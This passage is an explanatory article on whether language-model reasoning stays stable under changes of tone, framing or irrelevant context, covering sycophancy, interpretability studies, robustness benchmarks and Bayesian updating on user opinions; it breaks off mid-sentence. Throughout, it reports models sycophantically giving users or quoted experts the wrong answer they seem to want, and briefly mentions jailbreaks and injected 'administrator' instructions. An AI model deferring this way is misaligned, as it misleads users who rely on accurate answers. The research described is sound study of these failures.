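# Finding and protecting reasoning in language models that does not depend on tone or framing

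## What does it mean for reasoning not to depend on tone or framing?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Their answers can change because of parts of a prompt that have no bearing on the question, such as an angry tone, a leading remark or a paragraph of irrelevant text. Invariant learning, a branch of statistics and machine learning, looks for relations that hold across many different settings. It suggests that the computation worth keeping may be the one that works the same way in every setting.

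*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses the example question "What is 2 + 2?", with the options (A) 4 and (B) 5. The question alone is the *clean prompt*. Adding the sentence "A math expert usually answers (B)" in front of it makes a *wrapped prompt*, the same question with a cue added. No current model is likely to get this sum wrong, but similar remarks do pull models away from correct answers on harder exam questions. Giving users the answer they seem to want, even when it is wrong, is called *sycophancy*. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts deference to an expert quoted in the prompt as sycophancy, along with deference to the user's own opinion.

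A model that answers 4 both times has done what the user needs, but it may have reached 4 in a different way each time, or without doing any addition.

### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes what happens at layer $k$ in two steps:

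$$H'_k = H_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(H_{k-1}), \qquad H_k = H'_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k(H'_k)$$

Here $H$ holds one vector per token. The attention step consists of several *attention heads*, each of which copies information from some token positions to others. The *MLP block* (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the existing vector at each position, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can split the vector at any layer into the contributions of single components. A final step turns the vector at the last position into a score, or *logit*, for every candidate next token, and turns the scores into probabilities.

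In the example, the remark about the expert and the answer are at different positions. MLP blocks process each position separately, so the remark can affect the answer only through attention heads. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, traced how a user's opinion reaches the answer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers. They took factual questions on which the stated opinion made the model drop a correct answer. They then used *activation patching*, copying the last token's residual stream from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see whether the correct answer returned. Copying began to help at around layer 12, although the model settles on an answer only from layer 17 onward. A small set of early heads had already written the opinion into the stream, and this made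 the later lookup go wrong.

Many models also produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so a cue can act through the written text as well as through the prompt. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component computes. A *low-rank adapter* (LoRA) reduces how many numbers must be trained. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so the layer computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

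### Spurious features and environments

Training can leave a model open to a remark about an expert because it can reward the use of *spurious features*, which predict the answer in some settings but have no proper bearing on it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example, an imagined network that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are in green pasture and most of the camels are in desert, so the network can keep its training error low by using a spurious feature, the colour of the landscape. It then fails on cows at the beach.

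Their remedy uses information about where the data came from. Suppose that cows stand on grass in 80% of the photographs from one country and in 90% of those from another. Each country is an *environment*, meaning a setting with its own distribution of inputs and answers. The link between grass and cows is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label "cow" should not. Engineers commonly pool and shuffle their data before training, which hides this difference.

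For a language model, an environment can be a source of text. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) proposes that it can also be the context in which somebody asks the question: a persona, a discipline, a framing or a language. In the running example, the letter that the expert favours corresponds to the grass. Experts on arithmetic are mostly right in ordinary writing, so training on that writing rewards a model for relying on them. In a batch of prompts written to mislead, the expert is always wrong, but the sum of 2 and 2 is the same in both environments.

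The analogy is imperfect because grass never makes an animal a cow, whereas an expert's opinion is evidence on a question that the model cannot work out for itself. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) makes the related point that updating on claims in the context is not in itself undesirable, so deciding which remarks a model should disregard is a separate problem.

Stability is also easy to achieve. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a predictor which uses no features is perfectly invariant but has little predictive power. Similarly, a model that always picks option (A), here 4, will give the same answer to the clean prompt and the wrapped one.

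### Same answer, same activations, same computation

A model can stay the same across contexts in three respects. *Output invariance* means that the answer stays the same. *Representation invariance* means that the internal activations stay the same, which are the numbers in the residual stream and in the components that write to it. *Mechanism invariance* means that the same components use the same information in the same way to produce the answer. None of these guarantees the other two.

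One model might ignore the expert's remark. Either its attention heads don't carry the remark to the last position, or what they carry doesn't affect the scores for (A) and (B), so the model adds 2 and 2 as it did before. Another model might be influenced by the remark, shift towards (B), and cancel that shift before it answers. You can't tell the two models apart from their answers alone.

Cancellation of this sort does seem to occur. Feng and colleagues tested three open models on questions with and without a biasing remark, and with and without written reasoning. They cut each stretch of reasoning into ten parts and estimated the model's lean at each cut as the logit of the answer it gives to the unbiased prompt minus the logit of the answer the remark favours. When a model followed the remark if it had to answer at once but resisted it if it could reason first, the lean began on the remark's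 side and moved back during the reasoning, usually with no mention of the remark in the text. When a model resisted the remark under both conditions, the lean stayed on the unbiased side throughout, which is roughly what ignoring the remark would look like. The researchers sorted the cases by their final answers, so the side on which the lean ended was fixed in advance and only the path to it is informative. The distinction still matters in practice because the cases with a cancelled lean are, by construction, ones where the same model gave the remark's answer without written reasoning.

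Chen and colleagues give only half of such an account. They kept only questions on which the model followed the opinion it was given, so their early heads show how a model registers an opinion but not how it might cancel one.

A model's activations can also change considerably while its answer stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested models that read images together with text by rotating, shifting or cropping the pictures, or by printing a misleading instruction on them, such as "Answer is X". The printed instruction changed a small Qwen model's answer in 19.2% of trials. In one measurement, the average cosine similarity between the activations before and after the instruction was added (1 means the same direction) fell to 0.866, compared with about 0.99 when the picture was only shifted. Some of that drop must come from the trials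 in which the answer changed, but those were a minority. The paper distinguishes models that are merely lucky from robust ones, which have a stable internal state.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, explain how two rewordings of a prompt can both displace the activations a long way when only one of them changes the answer. Let $\delta$ be the displacement, and let $g$ be the direction in which the residual stream must move to increase the correct answer's lead over its rival. A small displacement changes the lead by about $g^{\top}\delta$. By this approximation, a long $\delta$ at right angles to $g$ has no effect, while a shorter one that points against $g$ can flip the answer. The approximation, taken halfway through Qwen3-32B, predicted failures poorly, and less well than the size of the lead on the clean prompt alone. A better predictor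 combined that lead with the size of the displacement on entering a chosen band of layers and its growth within the band. It ranked a failing case above a surviving one about 95% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 91% in Gemma 4 31B. The size of the displacement therefore helps predict failure, but it does not determine the outcome by itself, because in Qwen the researchers could alter the model's behaviour by changing the direction of part of the displacement while keeping its length the same.

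A model may also not use a difference in its activations, at least until later layers. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares three modes of sycophancy inside a model and finds that a simple classifier can tell them apart perfectly from the activations at layer 18. Deleting the relevant part of the activations at that layer hardly affects the output. The same deletion does about 80 times as much damage at layer 22 for one mode and at layer 26 for another. Training can also make a model's outputs more similar while its activations grow further apart, as happened when Irpan and colleagues taught Gemma 3 4B to give its clean-prompt responses to wrapped prompts.

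A model can use the same mechanism even when its output correctly changes. Chen and colleagues included a control in which they swapped the letters attached to two options and stated no opinion. The model correctly named a different letter. The late heads that mattered most for this switch were largely the ones that mattered when a user's opinion led the model astray (the correlation between a head's effects in the two conditions was 0.85). The model seems to use one lookup procedure in both cases, and the opinion seems to corrupt what it looks up. If so, part of the computation is already invariant, and the error arises before that part.

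A model's answer, its activations at the last position and its mechanism might all be the same in every framing even if the model relies on a shortcut. Lopez-Paz describes a network that learns to add three-digit binary numbers without error but may fail on four digits, probably because it has stored a table of sums and never learned to carry. If this network were asked for three-digit sums politely, angrily or with an expert's bad advice, it could look up the right answer every time without adding.

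On multiple-choice tests, too, a model's answers can stay the same across tones without any reasoning about the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing yields 10%. Because this classifier reads only the options, a remark placed around the question cannot change its answer. Ordinary models may not rely on this shortcut when they see the question, and Chandak and colleagues do not claim that they always do. Before the special training, the same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. But a researcher who varies only the tone of such questions cannot detect the shortcut. Lopez-Paz likewise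 acknowledges that comparing a model's answers across contexts, as he proposes, can expose artifacts of framing but not errors that run through the model's entire training corpus.

### A bound on how far the answer may move

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives output invariance a precise form. Write $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token after the context $x$, and let $T$ be a group of transformations that preserve the logic of the context. The model is approximately invariant under $T$ if, for every $t$ in $T$,

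$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose the clean prompt gives (A) a probability of 0.9 and (B) 0.1, and the wrapped prompt gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is 0.3. The model still prefers (A), so a test that records only the chosen letter would show no effect, even though the added remark quadrupled the probability of the wrong answer. No single probability can move by more than $\epsilon_T$, so the chosen answer cannot change if its lead on the clean prompt is more than $2\epsilon_T$. With $\epsilon_T = 0.3$, the lead of 0.8 in this example can shrink by at most 0.6. If the clean prompt had given 0.6 and 0.4, the same shift would have changed the answer to (B).

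The guarantee is weaker for written reasoning because the bound applies to one token at a time, and small differences can add up. Over $n$ tokens, the distance between the two distributions over whole texts may be as large as $n\epsilon_T$. With $\epsilon_T = 0.001$ and a thousand tokens of reasoning, the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so it guarantees nothing.

A model that always picks (A) satisfies the inequality with $\epsilon_T = 0$ as long as it gives the same reply under every transformation. Højer therefore defines a companion property, *inferential invariance*, which requires that where a rule of logic leads from $x$ to $y$, the model gives $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta_r$, and still does so under the transformations. The model that always picks (A) fails this test when the order of the options is reversed, but a stored table of sums passes as long as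 it contains every sum asked for. Both quantities describe only the model's output, so they don't show how the model produced it. Højer doubts that "reasoning" is the right word for anything language models do, and regards such invariances as statistical by-products of the training data, which neither the architecture nor the training objective enforces. Whether or not "reasoning" is the right word, ordinary training gives no assurance that a given model contains a computation of the desired kind.

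The first task is to find a computation that derives the answer from the question's content and works the same way in every framing that shouldn't matter. This requires distinguishing it from a bias that has been cancelled out and from a shortcut that the model uses across framings. The second task is to protect that computation from cues in the prompt and later fine-tuning, while leaving the model able to use remarks that carry evidence. Preserving that ability is hard. An intervention in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* substantially reduced sycophancy but also weakened the model's response to corrections from reliable sources.

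## How much do tone and framing change what models answer?

In 2024 Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's format, such as its layout or separators, could move a model's accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reports that format changes had little effect on the stronger models in a newer test. Emotional language, leading questions and irrelevant text still change answers. The size of the effect varies widely between models, and some measurement methods exaggerate it.

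### The cost of an emotional tone

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) used fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite 900 questions in six emotional tones while keeping the quantities the same. The set has 700 questions from two collections of school arithmetic, GSM8K and MultiArith, and 200 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge. The researchers used automatic checks, a second language model and human reviewers to look for versions that had altered the problem, and replaced those they found.

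In one problem, a man drives at 18 miles an hour, west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours, and the question is how far he ends up from home, which is 54 miles. In the disgusted version, he has to "slobber his way back east" at the same speed for the same time. Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, answered the original correctly but gave 234 for the disgusted version, which is the total distance driven.

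Dokme and colleagues tested eighteen models on both forms of the questions and report accuracy losses of 2 to 10 percentage points. When asked to answer directly, twelve open models, mostly from 2024, fell from an average of 78.6% to 73.5% on GSM8K and from 82.5% to 76.3% on ARC-Challenge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the GSM8K loss only slightly, from 5.1 points to 4.2. The researchers report a loss of 1 to 3% for o3 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, lost between 0.3 and 1.5 points depending on the dataset and prompt, which they describe as approaching the noise floor. Averaged over all eighteen models, disgust lowered accuracy the most, by 6.4 points, and joy the least, by 1.9.

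The tone in these tests was fairly restrained. When the researchers trained the rewriting model to express more emotion, the average loss in four small models rose from 2.8 to 17.5 points, even when only the rewrites that preserved the problem were counted.

To check whether any rewording would have the same effect, the researchers also had DeepSeek-V3 write unemotional paraphrases of about the same length. These changed accuracy by 1.4 points on average, in no consistent direction. In a smaller test on two models, archaic and bureaucratic versions did not lower accuracy, while versions full of grime and decay but without any emotion words lowered it by about 3.5 points. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from emotionally loaded content rather than from unusual style alone.

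The same rewriting models can also work in reverse, as a *neutralizer* that is given only the emotional version and turns it into plain prose. The model under test then answers the plain version. This restored the correct answer on 70% of the problems that the model had got wrong because of the emotional wording. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers selected these problems for having failed once, and almost any second rewording would fix some of them. Averages over all problems avoid this bias, and they still show a good recovery for the open models. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.6% to 73.5% with emotional wording and rose to 77.4% after neutralizing.

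On GSM8K, the six strongest models recovered much less. Their average accuracy fell from 96.5% to 94.2% with the emotional rewrites and rose only to 95.0% after neutralizing. GPT-5.4 scored 95.8% whether or not the neutralizer had removed the emotion. Something other than tone may explain much of the six models' loss on GSM8K. The checks had caught changes of meaning in about 1% of the emotional rewrites, and a similar share of missed errors would matter when the loss is only 2.3 points. On ARC-Challenge, the same models regained 1.7 of the 2.1 points they had lost.

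Telling models to ignore emotional language increased the loss in five of eight models, reduced it in two and made no difference in one.

### Flips that the average hides

A fall in average accuracy is a net figure, so it can be much smaller than the number of results that changed. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and adding an irrelevant paragraph to each question makes 50 of the correct answers wrong and 50 of the wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 80%, but 100 results, or 10%, have changed.

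Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, define two measures that expose such flips. Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly when it stands alone, and $s_{ij}$ the probability when irrelevant context $j$ comes first. With $M$ contexts and $N$ questions, the effect on one question and the *instability* of the model are

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}, \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

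The absolute value stops gains from cancelling losses. The second measure, *worst-tail degradation* (WTD), is the average drop in accuracy on the 10% of questions where accuracy falls most. If the model in the example always gives the same answer to the same prompt, its instability is 10%. Its WTD is 50%, because the worst 100 questions are the 50 whose answers went from right to wrong and 50 whose accuracy did not change.

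The contexts in the main experiment were 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, random strings of letters with no opinion, tone or information in them. The researchers put them in front of questions from four tests and switched the models' reasoning off, or to its lowest setting. These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy on the question alone | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
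|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest example. Its average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy on the worst tenth of the questions fell by almost 20 points. These figures do not cover the stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.5.

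Tone and framing hurt performance on different questions in different models. The correlation between two models' per-question effects averaged 0.00 on MMLU-Pro, although each model's own pattern was fairly repeatable. Removing a few badly written questions from a test therefore can't solve the problem. A model's uncertainty on the clean prompt helps somewhat to predict the size of the effect on a question, but not its direction.

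Even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused some instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing as the context grew from 10 to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected. In GPT-5.4, the effects of the shortest and longest contexts on individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.08), so testing with a short distraction does little to predict the effects of a long one.

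Reasoning helps up to a point. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed its gap with GPT-5.5, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation in either model. Asking the older GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7% to 6.4%. With GPT-5.4 at high effort, calculation errors largely disappeared, and the remaining failures mostly came from solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

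### Telling an effect from noise

A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right on 200 of the 1,000 questions and always gives the same answer to the rest. If you ask every question twice with identical prompts, you should expect about 50 answers to change from right to wrong and about 50 from wrong to right. That is the same 10% of flips as in the earlier example, but without the added paragraph. A count of flips therefore means little unless you also measure how often the answers change when the prompt stays the same.

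Zhang and colleagues asked each question 20 times alone and 20 times with context (twice with each of ten contexts). They then ran sham experiments, drawing both the "before" and the "after" group from the 20 answers given without context, and subtracted the average sham result from the real one. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the raw instability was 4.6% and the sham average was 2.2%, so about half of the apparent effect was noise, leaving the 2.4% in the table. The correction matters most for worst-tail degradation, because the worst tenth of a noisy list always includes some questions that look bad by chance.

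Framing can also change answers far more than random sampling does. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presents the same risks to models as either possible gains or possible losses and asks for advice. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeated answers to the same framing disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to opposite framings disagreed 34.3% of the time, so sampling explains only about a fifth of the disagreement between framings.

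Dokme and colleagues avoided sampling noise by using greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses its most probable next token. This makes the answers repeatable, but if two options are nearly tied, almost any edit to the prompt can change which one the model chooses. A changed answer then shows that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that it is sensitive to anger or disgust in particular. *TEMPER* includes unemotional paraphrases to distinguish the effect of emotion from the effect of rewording.

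A convincing test of framing needs two baselines, one that repeats the same prompt and one that makes a harmless edit to it. In *Robust Is Salient* (2026), two adversarial framings changed the options chosen by all seven models. Repeating the shorter base prompt produced no disagreements, so with that baseline alone, every change would seem to come from the framings. But a neutral sentence in the same place also changed the chosen option in 14% to 37% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 11 of the 14 combinations of model and framing, the framing's effect was indistinguishable from that of the neutral sentence.

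### Leading questions and labels on sources

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether naming an answer in a question makes a model more likely to give that answer. They collected 756 contexts from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics, and wrote dozens of questions about most of them. One context is a post by somebody who wants to sue a shop that has closed. The correct category is "courts", and a model might be asked "Is this a courts question?" or "Is this a consumer question?" A model that merely agrees will get only the first one right.

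In the multiple-choice part, this leading wording strongly affected small models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.4% of the time when the question named the correct option and 34.3% when it named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. The larger model scored lower when the question named the correct option, which suggests that some of the small model's correct answers there were mere agreement. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also separates correct from incorrect opinions, using 21 ways of wording a user's claim, and compares the results with accuracy on the question alone.

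Kim and colleagues also report a *strict accuracy*, which counts a context as correct only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. On multiple-choice questions, mean accuracy ranged from 48.0% to 60.3% across nine open models, but strict accuracy ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%. On yes-or-no questions, strict accuracy was zero for every model. A high score is hard to reach on these questions because the average context has about 63 versions. A model that answered 95% of them correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only 4% of contexts. The tested models answered between 52% and 61% correctly, not far above guessing.

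The researchers used greedy decoding with one answer per prompt, so they had no repeated samples to compare. Instead, they calculated the strict accuracy each model would reach if its errors were independent. For multiple choice, this was less than one context in a million, far below what they observed. The errors are therefore not purely random, and a model tends to get some contexts right however the question is framed and to fail repeatedly on others. The calculation doesn't show how much of the remaining inconsistency a harmless rewording would also cause. The results describe models of the Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 generation, answering without written reasoning.

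*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) compared how much a source's label and its position in the prompt influence a model's choice. Fitch gave a small model, Gemma 4-e4b, an older official guideline and a newer team update that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had it choose one. Fitch measured the model's preference directly from its probabilities, which removes sampling noise, but the probabilities may still reflect a bias towards one of the words or towards whatever comes first.

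Each pair of words therefore appeared in four arrangements. Let $e_1$ to $e_4$ be the model's preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile" in each, measured as a difference in log-probability. The newer source recommends "Waterfall" in arrangements 1 and 2 and "Agile" in 3 and 4, while "Waterfall" comes last in 1 and 4 and first in 2 and 3. The effects of framing and position are then

$$F = \tfrac{1}{4}(e_1 + e_2 - e_3 - e_4), \qquad P = \tfrac{1}{4}(e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4)$$

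A general liking for the word "Waterfall" adds the same amount to all four values, so it cancels out of both formulas. In the cleanest condition, $F$ was 1.054 and $P$ was −0.265; the minus sign means the model favoured the first source. Moving the "newer" framing from one word to the other changed the odds by a factor of about 8, and swapping the order changed them by a factor of about 1.7. Small changes in wording made the position effect vary fivefold, so neither number is a fixed property of the model. The study covers only 13 word pairs. It also measures how much framing and order influence the answer, not whether that influence is an error, since a newer source may well deserve more trust.

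### Which changes do the most damage?

Golsefid compared several kinds of change on one scale. The study turned 100 GSM8K problems into 4,473 tests in seven families, each with five levels. Six families keep the answer the same: paraphrase, typing noise, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra padding and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable, so the model should refuse. A model's *collapse point* in a family is the lowest level at which its accuracy drops below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

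The two stronger models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not collapse under any of the first five families. GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the first level of irrelevant sentences, and Phi-4-mini at the second level of typing noise. All four collapsed under conflicting instructions, though the stronger pair did so only at the highest level, where the added text is presented as having an administrator's authority. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Golsefid ran each original problem three times to get a more stable baseline, but ran each altered version only once. The 80% threshold makes a collapse from noise alone unlikely, but it also misses losses as small as those in *TEMPER*.

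Typing errors may harm newer models more than this suggests. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrupted one letter in 10% of the words in four sets of questions, and repeated this with three random selections. When the errors came from hitting neighbouring keys, GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 points at high reasoning effort. Reasoning therefore made this problem worse, although it had helped greatly against pseudo-words. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" hardly affected the open models in the main experiment. A filler leaves the rest of the question intact, whereas a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens.

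### How training can create the dependence

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, showed how a model can come to rely on the form of a sentence. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern (a fixed sequence of parts of speech) as a spurious feature, like the grass in photos of cows. For example, facts about countries always came in one pattern and facts about genres in another.

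The researchers then put the same facts into a pattern that belonged to a different subject. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 92% to 51%, and that of the 13-billion-parameter model from 94% to 40%. When they kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the 7-billion-parameter model still gave the original answer 90% of the time. With random words in the same pattern, it gave that answer 22% of the time, so the pattern alone was not enough to explain the 90% result.

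Evidence that ordinary training has the same effect is weaker. On a test of sentiment in tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms fell from 69% on "in-domain" patterns to 36% on "cross-domain" ones. But Shaib and colleagues did not control GPT-4o's training, and for such models they counted a pattern as in-domain if the model had already answered correctly with it. A gap would therefore appear even if the only difference was that some patterns were harder to understand. They also acknowledge that they can't confirm GPT-4o was trained on the data.

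Emotional tone could become a cue in much the same way, because arithmetic problems in training data rarely use angry or disgusted wording. Dokme and colleagues suspect that such wording is underrepresented, but they did not vary the training data to test this.

The later stages of training can also increase a model's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B at successive stages and found that fine-tuning on example answers changed its accuracy only modestly but increased its instability substantially. Further training on preferred answers raised both. In Qwen3.5-9B, instability was 3.7% before these later stages and 6.3% after them. The researchers calculated these figures from the probability of the correct option, so sampling noise is not the cause. Instability may rise because later training makes models more confident, so that a change of answer moves the probability further.

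## Which changes of context should leave the answer unchanged?

Whether a changed answer is a mistake depends on what changed in the prompt. An angry tone should not affect the answer to a sum, but replacing "east" with "west" in a question about a driver's route should. An *admissible transformation* is a change of context that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Calling a model's reasoning invariant means little until someone specifies which transformations are admissible, and this cannot be determined from data alone.

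### Where the list comes from

The philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Invariances* (2001), defined an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. His main example was special relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about the length of a rod and the time between two events. They agree about the space-time interval, which combines distance and time, so Nozick counted the interval as objective but not the length. He thought invariance explains why people can reach an objective fact from different angles, why they can agree about it, and why it holds whatever they believe or want.

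Nozick did not think anyone could list the admissible transformations in advance. In passages that Lopez-Paz quotes, he says that scientists discover the transformations along with the facts. They start with regularities that people notice naturally, look for transformations under which these hold, and revise both when a new fact doesn't fit. Length, for example, was invariant under the transformations of classical mechanics, which kept space and time separate, but not under the transformations of relativity that physicists later adopted.

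Reviewing Nozick's book in The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn objected that invariance alone does not pick out what is objective. A bottle keeps its shape when you move it, but it also keeps its position when you dent or paint it. By Nozick's reasoning, position would then be objective and shape and colour would not. This is a serious problem for a definition of objectivity, but a test of a language model needs only a list of changes that don't matter to the question being asked. The list must come from the question, because painting the bottle changes the answer if the question is about its colour but not if it is about its position.

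James Woodward, another philosopher whom Lopez-Paz quotes, treats invariance as relative and approximate. A relation can hold under some changes and break under others, so a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it names the changes. Lopez-Paz adds that relations can be partly ranked by the sets of changes under which they hold. A model whose answers stay the same under both anger and flattery is more invariant than one whose answers stay the same only under flattery. Neither can be ranked against a model whose answers stay the same only under typing errors, because the sets of changes don't overlap.

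Social scientists face the same difficulty when they choose which groups or settings to test a causal claim across. Federica Russo writes in *What invariance is and how to test for it* (2014) that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing them, because deciding which populations are relevant is a large part of the research.

More data would not remove the need to decide which changes of context should leave the answer unchanged. Training text can show how often experts are right about sums, but not whether a model should rely on the experts or do the sum itself. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) leaves such decisions to the analyst. For instance, using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable for some purposes but not others.

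### When a user's opinion is evidence

McGinn also argues that a rational belief must respond to good reasons, and a user's remark can be one. Bayes' rule shows how much the remark should change the belief.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and the user then says that the answer is B. Let $r$ be the probability that such users name the right answer, whichever it is. The new probability of B is then

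$$P(B \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{r\,P(B)}{r\,P(B) + (1-r)\,P(A)}$$

If such users are right 60% of the time, this is 0.18/0.46, or about 39%. The model should become less sure of A but still answer A. If they are right 90% of the time, it is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, and the model should switch. The threshold for switching is $r$ = 70%, the model's own confidence in A.

A model that is nearly certain has little reason to change its answer when a user disagrees. If it gives "2 + 2 = 5" a probability of one in ten thousand, and a user who is right 90% of the time asserts it, the probability should rise to only about nine in ten thousand.

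The rule also depends on how the user's mistakes are distributed. On a test with ten options, a user who is right 60% of the time and spreads errors evenly would name B only 4% of the time when A is correct. In the example, the model's probability for B should then rise from 30% to about 85%. Real errors tend to cluster on the tempting options, which makes an opinion weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. An opinion adds no evidence if the user took it from the same web page the model used to reach its 30% estimate.

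A user's anger alone usually shouldn't change the model's answer. If angry users who say B are right as often as calm users who say B, anger multiplies the numerator and both terms of the denominator in Bayes' rule by the same factor, so it cancels. When a programmer runs the model's code and angrily reports that it failed, the evidence is the failed run, so a calm report of it should count just as much.

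A bare "Are you sure?" also carries little information about the answer, but *Room to Reconsider* (2026) presents evidence that such a challenge helps models correct themselves when they have room to reason before replying. The improvement would then come from the extra reasoning, not from anything the user knows. A test that counts every changed answer as a failure would penalise these corrections.

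### Measuring how far a model moves too much

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured sycophancy as a departure from Bayesian updating. They asked models for four probabilities: that an outcome X will occur, that a piece of evidence E would appear if X were true, that E would appear if X were false, and that X will occur given E. By Bayes' rule, the first three determine what the fourth should be. The method compares a model with its own stated beliefs, so it works without a known correct answer. The researchers applied it to questions about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given country.

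The researchers then asked for the fourth probability again after adding an opinion in favour of X, attributed either to the user or to a named third person, who served as a control. If an opinion is evidence, it should count about equally from either source, so they treated any extra shift towards the user's opinion as sycophancy. When they asked each question once, attributing the opinion to the user moved Llama 3.2 3B's log-odds by 0.62 more than attributing it to the third person did. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was only 0.08, while the third person's opinion moved the log-odds by 0.32, so most of the model's response was not specific to the user. A larger shift for the user is not always irrational, since users may know more than a stranger about their own conversations.

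Their second measure, the change in distance from the Bayesian answer, is harder to interpret because that answer is based on E but not on the opinion. A model that started at the Bayesian answer and gave the opinion some weight would therefore look less rational. The researchers also split the cases by whether the model's first estimate was too high or too low. GPT-4o-mini's error grew by 0.097 when the estimate was too high and shrank by 0.104 when it was too low. The split largely explains these opposite changes, because raising an estimate that is too high must increase the error, while raising one that is too low reduces it unless the model overshoots.

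Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, avoid the problem by choosing cases in which the user's opinion should carry almost no weight. They wrote prompts about 349 claims on which a user is unlikely to know anything that the model does not, and removed prompts that offered new evidence. Other language models then estimated how strongly each prompt and each reply supported the claim. If $v$ is the support in the prompt and $c$ the support in the reply, the score is 100 times the average slope $\beta$ in

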